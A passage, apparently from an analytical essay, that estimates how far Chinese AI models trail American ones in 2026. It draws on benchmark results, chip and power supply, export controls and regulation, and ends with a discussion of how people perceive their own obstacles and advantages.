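| Epoch AI | Average since January | Combined index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Undated | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | July | Personal judgment | 6–8 months |
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October | Personal judgment | About 6 months |
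| Zhang, in China Daily | October | Personal judgment | 2–3 months |
| Raschka | December | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

Sullivan's estimate of six months is near the middle of the range. Raschka's figures also show that which country leads can depend on which models are compared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so China led the United States by about three months among open-weight models.

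### How eight months can look like 3%

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models released within days of each other, show why a model can score almost as well as a rival on one test and still lag far behind it in time. On a test of competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 Pro 97%. On PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

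CAISI combined its tests with a method that psychologists use for exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, on a common scale:

odds of solving a task = 3^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 200)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CAISI put GPT-5.5's ability at 1260 and V4 Pro's at 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any task are about 12.5 times (3^2.3) V4 Pro's. The table applies this ratio to three invented tasks.

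| Task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | 2.8 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Very hard | 2% | 20% | 18 points |

Each row describes the same two models, which CAISI estimates are about eight months apart. If American models took those eight months to improve from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's, each point of score represents nearly three months of progress on the easy task and less than a week on the medium one. A nearly solved test is therefore a poor way to estimate the gap in months, because a tiny error in the score changes the estimate so much.

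However, this doesn't fully explain the 3% gap on LiveBench. Scores of 83.4 and 81.1 leave room for improvement, and the same arithmetic would give a lag of only about two weeks. Either many of the remaining LiveBench tasks are faulty or far too hard for both models, or Chinese models really are closer on the abilities that LiveBench measures. DeepSeek also had five months to improve its models after V4 Pro.

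### Kimi K3 and what Moonshot claimed for it

Moonshot released Kimi K3 and likened it to the best American models, such as Claude Fable. A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In the first test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

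McGuire said the assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. The assessment's text gives no figure in months, and its overall estimate for Kimi K3 is unusually uncertain because it is based only on the V8 test.

The assessment also doesn't refute Moonshot's claim, which was about general performance. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's general ranking in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Raschka's measure, the model was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot had therefore exaggerated, but by less than the hacking results alone suggest.

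Some of the gap was in reliability. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. All three would score the same on a test that counted a single success as a pass, but the difference matters to a company that needs the job done every time. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this kind of gap is common. According to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, he finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

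Copying could also make a model's abilities uneven, because a model that learns from a rival's answers would be strongest on the kinds of task those answers cover. McGuire said Kimi K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude, which he took as a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Chinese media dispute such allegations, which 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) called groundless. If the allegations are true, the measured lag understates how far behind Chinese developers would be without American models to copy, though it would still reflect what Chinese models can do now.

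Chinese models tend to be cheaper to use, which estimates of the gap in months usually ignore. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Opus was therefore about 70 times as expensive as V4 Pro. But McGuire noted that Moonshot charged more for Kimi K3 than some versions of the leading American models cost.

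### What Chinese developers said about themselves

On 10 January 2026, several of China's leading AI researchers spoke at a Beijing summit hosted by Zhipu and Tsinghua University (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. One of his reasons was that American developers might have better, undisclosed models, according to Particle News' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking US*.

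Neither man was clearly too pessimistic. Nobody can check Lin's forecast until at least 2029, and the small gap on public tests doesn't contradict it, since a developer can stay three months behind for years without overtaking the leader. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had grown since January 2025, which gives Tang's remark some support, although AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking. American export controls also limited both men's access to advanced chips, which gave them good reason to expect trouble. Because these controls targeted China, they could have worsened its relative position.

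The speakers may also have been trying to influence their own government. One analyst suggested that they wanted Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). But Zhipu had gone public only days before, so Tang had a strong reason to sound confident in front of investors, which makes his pessimism somewhat more believable.

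By June, Tang sounded quite different. Elon Musk predicted on X that China would match Claude Fable 5 "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027. Tang replied, "Won't take that long", according to 新智元's *清华唐杰正面硬刚马斯克* (2026). Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 about a week earlier and was promoting it. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reported that the model ranked second in the world by one measure.

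Tang was right, at least on Raschka's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, available by late October, reached a level that Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach and that Fable 5 had not. Musk had overestimated the American lead by at least two months. But Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available, and Fable 5.2 soon followed, so China still had not matched Anthropic's best model.

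Tang's two statements are therefore compatible. Chinese developers could match any given American model within months while the newest American model moved further ahead. His own company's results also gave him new evidence in June. But he made the pessimistic statement when his industry wanted help from Beijing and the confident one when he had a product to sell, so neither reliably shows what he privately believed.

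### What Americans said about themselves

American opinion also moved quickly with each release. In July, after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 84 days behind on the day it came out, a gap that can be described as either 12 weeks or nearly three months. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it from third place to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking.

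Like its predecessor, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind the leading models soon after its release. When it appeared in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. By 4 December, it trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Comparisons made on the day of a Chinese release usually understate the average gap, because American developers have not yet responded with new models.

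American speakers also had their own aims. Sullivan, who credited the lead largely to access to chips, wanted guardrails on AI and warned against a race in which neither country would take steps on safety. A six-month lead suits that argument because it suggests that the United States has time for some caution. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American competitiveness, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the contest increasingly "neck and neck". He was urging the United States to work more aggressively with its allies against China.

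McGuire wanted to cut Chinese companies off from American computing power. His estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead suited that goal, because it implied that the lead was worth protecting and that China was close enough to be a threat. This does not show that these speakers misreported their beliefs, and outside measures supported both Sullivan and McGuire.

### Which way the errors ran

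In the October estimates, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and Zhang put it at two or three, so each gave the figure more favorable to his own country. If both countries underrated themselves, Americans would give a smaller figure than the Chinese. But Sullivan and Zhang may have had different measures in mind, each figure is close to at least one outside estimate, and two people can't represent the views of their countries.

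The January summit is the best evidence of Chinese pessimism, but there are no American estimates from the same month to compare it with. Claims that the American lead was only weeks were probably too pessimistic, while Musk's forecast was too confident. The public statements of 2026 therefore show no consistent tendency for either country to underrate itself. They are also a poor test of the shared-circumstance effect, because nobody asked the speakers how a difficulty facing both countries had changed their own country's chances.

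Unreleased models add an uncertainty that better tests can't remove. Raschka noted that developers may have reached the scores in his index earlier with private models. The effect on the lag depends on how long each side waits before releasing a model:

lag between internal models = lag between released models + American wait − Chinese wait

Suppose that a Chinese developer releases a model three months after an American developer releases one of equal ability. If the American developer kept its finished model private for four months and the Chinese developer for one, the real lag was 3 + 4 − 1, or six months. If the waits were reversed, the lag was 3 + 1 − 4, or zero, though the release dates would be the same.

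If American developers began to keep their best models private for longer, the lag between released models could shrink while the real lag grew. Tang worried about this in January, and tests of released models can't show whether he was right. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow in July, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

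## Shortages of chips and electric power

Outsiders can check beliefs about compute more easily than beliefs about unreleased models, because a large data centre is hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's computing power largely from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs.

People in both countries say that shortages hold them back. Chinese technology leaders were cautious about their prospects in January 2026, partly because they had less compute, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Americans worry more about electricity, which Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes as China's advantage. In May, the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argued that the United States, unlike China, had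 "made little headway" against its own barriers. Both countries could be right that they trail, China on chips and the United States on power.

### Targeted and shared limits

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls target advanced AI rather than the chip industry, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

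China's own import restrictions, as well as US export controls, limit Chinese developers' access to chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026), but Beijing also restricts imports because it wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips. Moonshot reportedly got around both countries' rules to train Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026). A shortage of chips puts a Chinese developer at a disadvantage whichever government causes it.

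Other shortages affect everyone. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects this growth to be limited by slow connections to the grid and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit.

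These shortages affect rivals to different degrees. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, can buy this memory abroad, while export controls leave its Chinese rival Huawei heavily dependent on Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028.

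The effect of a shortage also depends on what a country already lacks. Chips are useless without power, and power is useless without chips, so:

compute in use = the smaller of (what the chips can do) and (what the power supply can run)

Suppose country A has 8 gigawatts of power for chips that need 10, while country B has 20 gigawatts for chips that need 2.

| Situation | A can run | B can run | A's advantage |
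|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 GW | 2 GW | 4 times |
| A memory shortage cuts both countries' chips by 20% | 8 GW | 1.6 GW | 5 times |
| Local opposition cuts A's power by a quarter | 6 GW | 2 GW | 3 times |

Both countries face the memory shortage, but it harms only country B, because country A had more chips than it could power. Local opposition harms only A, which still stays well ahead. Extra power stations would not help B until it had more chips. Real countries are more complicated, since a developer may lack chips at one site and power at another.

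### The DeepSeek alarm of January 2025

DeepSeek's release of two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, gave Americans a chance to test their beliefs about the chip controls. The company's free chatbot quickly topped the app rankings, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first export rules.

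On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of the company's market value. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Others called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that helped set off fears of a missile gap.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that controls can hold back a whole country's AI industry more easily than they can prevent a single training run, so the shock was natural for anyone who had expected them to stop China from building strong models at all. If one country has 100 units of compute, another has 15, and training a leading model takes 10, both can train one. The first then has 90 units left for experiments, customers and other developers, while the second has 5, a difference that someone comparing only the two models will miss.

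DeepSeek also had an unusually large supply of chips. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and spent about $180 million on two data centres. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time, all of them large technology companies. V3 therefore showed what one of the best-equipped Chinese developers could do. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

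DeepSeek had published its methods for training models cheaply, so American developers could use them too. If a new method doubles what every chip can achieve, 100 units and 15 units of compute become the equivalent of 200 and 30, and the ratio stays the same. Yet many Americans treated the methods as a gain for China alone, and some observers concluded that cheap training had made America's advantage in compute worthless.

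Focalism fits this mistake better than egocentrism does, because everyone was asking what China could do. Egocentrism would have produced the opposite mistake, since Americans would have thought first of what cheaper training could do for them. The quality of the models also justified some loss of confidence. The fall in Nvidia's shares is weaker evidence that anyone misjudged America's rank. Investors may have been worried about Nvidia's sales rather than America's position, because they feared that developers everywhere would need fewer chips. That fear has not come true so far. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank.

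Nearly two years later, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so anyone who expected the controls to prevent competitive models was wrong. But Chinese developers have kept seeking American chips. The White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, and Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that China was becoming more reliant on American technology.

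Chinese hardware has also improved. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Even if the claim is true, one large training run does not show that China has enough chips for all its developers.

RAND concluded in 2025 that the controls had substantially slowed China. The size of the effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without controls, or with controls properly enforced from the start.

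### How much compute each country has

Cottier and Bye studied a site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power from the cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the buildings. They estimated that about 113,000 chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model that researchers use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

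Horinger also provides less compute per watt than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's September ranking of data centres puts Colossus 2 at 946. Huawei's site therefore uses 18% as much power to provide 7% as much compute, or about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute. China's abundant electricity makes such inefficient chips less of a problem, but compensating for them uses up some of its advantage in power.

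One site is weak evidence about a whole country, so it helps to compare other measures. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted all data centres, including those that do not run AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplied the computing power of each company's chips by the number it makes. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the research firm Rhodium Group, compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

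| Measure | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, end of 2026 | 2.3 times (56 GW against 24 GW) | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Compute available, before stricter enforcement | About 6 times | Rhodium Group |
| Compute at Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | Cottier and Bye |
| Total compute of chips produced, Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 times | Somala and Bye |

The advantage in chip production is much larger than the advantage in available compute, mainly because Chinese companies also use American chips, some bought legally, some rented and some smuggled. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power of the Horinger site. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports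 in server exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made, so its figure includes servers that arrived through countries such as Malaysia. The trade figures also cover ordinary servers, but the high average prices suggest that many contained AI chips.

Chinese pessimism about chips therefore matches a measured disadvantage. The optimistic claims are harder to believe. In August 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also described China as close behind. Huawei wants customers for its chips and Nvidia wants permission to sell in China, so both companies stood to gain from such claims. Epoch AI agreed that year that Chinese chips were catching up in their specifications, but found their software so unreliable that Chinese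 developers would keep preferring Western chips.

Even without export controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones. Brookings notes that Chinese developers are also short of capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

### The rule on rented chips

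Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November makes this much harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or to their subsidiaries. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American and meets certain conditions. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the limits on shipments.

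Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This implies that it now releases a major model about every six months. If the frontier moves at a steady pace, the effect on its average position is:

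average lag = lag on the day of release + half the time between releases

A developer that is three months behind on each release day and releases a model every six months is six months behind on average. If it releases a model only once a year, it is nine months behind on average and 15 months behind just before each release. The lag could be longer still, because a company with less compute might also release weaker models. For China as a whole, the lag should grow less, since other developers may release models in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

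Moonshot is probably right to expect to lose ground to American developers, but how much ground it will lose is less certain. A licensing requirement is not a complete ban, and Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Moonshot may also have wanted its warning to persuade Beijing to relax its own limits on imports.

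The table shows Rhodium Group's estimates of how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies under a lenient and a strict American policy. The lenient policy lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. The strict policy ends that access, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell the H200.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
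|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The United States stays ahead in every case, but its lead ranges from three to 17 times. Rhodium Group thought an inconsistent mixture of the two policies was most likely. Chip sales could change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where McGuire works, calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

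### Power and opposition in the United States

American developers have more chips than their Chinese rivals but more trouble getting the electricity to run them. The IEA found that planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, and that some will never be built. It found the same in Denmark and Finland.

Public opposition adds to the delays. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that local opponents blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It also cites a New York Times and Siena poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed building data centres. The paper gives no source for the number of projects and counts cancelled and delayed projects together. Developers may also move a blocked project elsewhere,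 so the country would lose time but not the whole investment.

García Herrero argues that China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States and can connect data centres with less political conflict. American pessimism about power therefore has a basis, but it is a mistake to infer that the United States is behind, or soon will be, in usable compute. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States by May 2025, and American projects move faster than those in most other countries. It also calls the lead fragile, because limits on the grid, permits and political support are tightening.

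China's spare electricity would be a more serious worry if China had enough chips to use it, which looks unlikely before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The spare electricity would matter more if China developed a more efficient generation of chips or imported chips in large numbers.

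American Global Strategies' complaint is therefore half right. The United States has made less progress than China on electricity, but China is still far from solving its shortage of chips. An American official would be wrong to count the worldwide shortages of memory and power equipment as reasons for falling behind China, because both countries face them. The memory shortage probably hurts Huawei's customers more than Nvidia's. A developer that wants faster permits or public money for the grid also has reason to warn about China, regardless of which country it believes is ahead.

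### Developers who say they are short of compute

The best-supplied companies also complain about scarce chips. In February 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, and would have to release its GPT-4.5 model in stages. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

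Both companies may well have been short of compute for their customers or their plans without having less than their rivals. In March 2025, the month after Altman's complaint, people used ChatGPT about 5 billion times and DeepSeek's chatbot about 800 million times, by IFP's count. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, and a company growing that fast can run out of chips even if it has more of them than anyone else.

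Measurements support Chinese developers' complaints that they have less compute than their American competitors. Comparing American developers with one another is harder, because it would require each company's total compute on the same date, including what it rents. A developer with less compute may not have a worse model. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, yet Musk rated its forthcoming Grok 4.8 below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

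Neither Altman nor Anthropic said that the shortage was making the company fall behind, so their complaints are not evidence of the shared-circumstance effect. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic said the United States was ahead and urged the government to extend the lead by further restricting China's access to compute. The essay was lobbying, but it shows that a developer can struggle to buy enough chips without arguing that its side is losing.

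## Claims that regulation handicaps one's own side

Unlike a chip shortage, a rule can sometimes be removed by lobbying, so companies have a reason to call rules a handicap whether or not they believe it. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Union to postpone the main parts of its AI Act by two years, arguing that complicated rules endangered Europe's competitiveness. That November, Trump wrote on social media that China would easily catch the United States if each of the 50 states regulated AI in its own way.

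Trump had already used the argument against a federal rule. Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order requiring leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that Trump considered the requirement a threat to innovation and to the American lead over China.

A Chinese developer could make the same complaint, that Beijing's controls slow it down while its American rivals do as they please. But Chinese companies need the regulator's approval to launch products, so they have good reason to keep such complaints private. The nearest public equivalent is their apparent effort to persuade Beijing to let them buy more American chips.

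Europeans who complain that their rules put them at a disadvantage to Americans, and Americans who complain of the same disadvantage to the Chinese, could both be right if Europe has the strictest rules and China the loosest. But if Chinese developers also believe that their rules are stricter than American ones, developers in at least one of the two countries are wrong. Working out which requires knowing what China's rules require. China does regulate AI, so Trump was mistaken if he meant otherwise when he told *60 Minutes* that China had no guardrails.

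### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that put AI systems on the European market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An American or Chinese developer that sells in Europe has the same obligations there as a European one. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it for the first time, partly to reduce the burden on companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

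| Date | What takes effect under the amended Act |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and a deadline for existing systems to mark what they generate as AI-made |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire |
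| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that must already meet safety laws |

The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year. Companies may already be spending money to prepare for them, but rules that do not yet apply cannot explain much of the current gap between Europe and the United States.

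Before releasing a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people in China, its provider must complete a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, this applies to companies that develop, fine-tune or run a model themselves. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app. Local offices handle these registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and every live product must display its number.

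The regulator can take down services that have not filed, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). AI companions that reach a million registered users also need a security assessment.

These procedures have not stopped companies from launching AI services in large numbers. Cui (2025) reported that the regulator had registered 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 988 by June 2026. Registrations rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to 40 a month in the first half of 2026. But the totals don't show how long companies waited, how many the regulator rejected or how much work went into making the models acceptable.

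### Government access in the United States

No American law requires developers to get federal approval before releasing a model, but in 2026 the government gained something close to that power. In May, Trump was about to sign an order on government access to unreleased models when the White House called off the ceremony, reportedly after phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

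The order told security agencies to create a classified test of how well models can hack. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the new system. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause rules out a mandatory licence.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that Sam Altman called this "bad news" and that the government allowed a broad launch 12 days later.

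Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also considers the result a licensing system in practice. Conner wrote both articles, so they count as one opinion, but the consultancy RANE reached a similar view. By mid-October the administration had not published the detailed framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

This arrangement fits the complaint better than the European rules do, because in practice it restricts American developers but not Chinese ones. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the arrangement could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. State laws fall in between. A state can require audits of every company that offers a powerful model to its residents, but it would struggle to enforce that requirement on a Chinese developer whose model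 anyone can download.

The known delays, 19 days for Anthropic's models and 12 for GPT-5.6, were short compared with the American lead over China, which most outside estimates put at three to eight months. A review also doesn't have to slow research, because a developer can work on its next model while it waits. If only American releases had to wait 30 days, the lag between released models would shrink by a month without any change in the underlying gap in capability.

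Developers would still lose a month of sales each time. Uncertainty may cost them more, since they cannot plan around rules they haven't seen. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the government's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

### Why people notice obstacles more than advantages

The psychologists Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich proposed in 2016 that people notice obstacles more than advantages because overcoming an obstacle requires attention. They called this the headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry, after the way cyclists keep noticing a headwind but soon forget a tailwind.

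In several of their seven studies, rival groups each thought that the rules or the people in charge favoured the other. In the first, both Democrats and Republicans thought that the Electoral College, the system for electing the American president, worked against their own party, which could not be true of both. Gilovich says in *The Enemies of Gratitude*, an interview on the podcast Hidden Brain, that people who followed politics more closely believed this more strongly, because they heard more about their own side's difficulties. The same may be true of a company's regulatory lawyers, who spend their days on the rules that apply to their employer.

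For another study, Davidai and Gilovich read American football fans' Reddit comments about the league's newly announced schedule. The fans wrote far more about their team's hard games than its easy ones. Gilovich told a podcast from the brokerage Charles Schwab about a study of siblings, in which people agreed that parents tend to be stricter with their first child, but first-born children believed it much more strongly than later-born ones. Academics thought that journals, grant panels and tenure committees treated their own subfield more harshly than others, and those who had their difficulties in mind were more inclined to endorse morally questionable behaviour.

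People may exaggerate such difficulties to excuse their failures, but a laboratory experiment suggests they may also do so simply because difficulties take up more of their time. Participants completed several rounds of two tasks, one of which was slower and more annoying, and afterwards overestimated how many rounds had been the annoying kind. Compliance work could leave a similar impression on a company because it takes up meetings and delays launches, whereas the absence of a rule takes up no time.

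This bias differs from the shared-circumstance effect. Suppose two developers each have obstacles worth 10 points and advantages worth 10 points. Each counts all of its own obstacles but only half of its own advantages, and so scores itself at 5 − 10, or −5. Because it sees its rival from outside, it counts only half of the rival's obstacles and advantages, and scores the rival at 5 − 5, or 0. Each developer concludes that it is 5 points behind.

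If a government then gives both developers an extra advantage worth 4 points, each counts 2 points for itself and 2 for its rival, and still thinks it is 5 points behind. The shared-circumstance effect would instead make both more hopeful. So a company that complains just as much after its government relaxes the rules for everyone may be showing the headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry, although it would also keep complaining if it were lobbying.

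In *The Privileges We Do and Do Not See*, Smith, Davidai and Gilovich (2025) found in seven more studies, with 1,526 people, that when people do notice their advantages, they think mostly of help from other people and less of their circumstances. An American developer might therefore remember a favour from an official but overlook that its country has most of the world's advanced AI computing clusters.

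None of these studies tested companies or governments. Missing information could explain some of the results, because people hear more about their own parents' strictness or rejected papers in their own subject than about anyone else's. It explains the electoral map result less well, because both parties can see the same map.

### When the complaint is right

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still cost some companies more than others. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, such as the cost of hiring a lawyer to interpret the rule, while part of it grows with sales in the regulated market. As a share of a company's revenue:

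burden = *F* ÷ *R* + *v* × *s*

*F* is the fixed cost, *R* is the company's total revenue, *v* is the variable cost for each euro of sales in the regulated market, and *s* is the share of revenue from that market. The table uses invented figures, with a fixed cost of €200,000 and a variable cost of 1%.

| Company | Total revenue | Share of revenue from the EU | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| European start-up | €10 million | 80% | 2.8% of revenue |
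| American start-up | €10 million | 20% | 2.2% |
| American giant | €50 billion | 20% | 0.2% |
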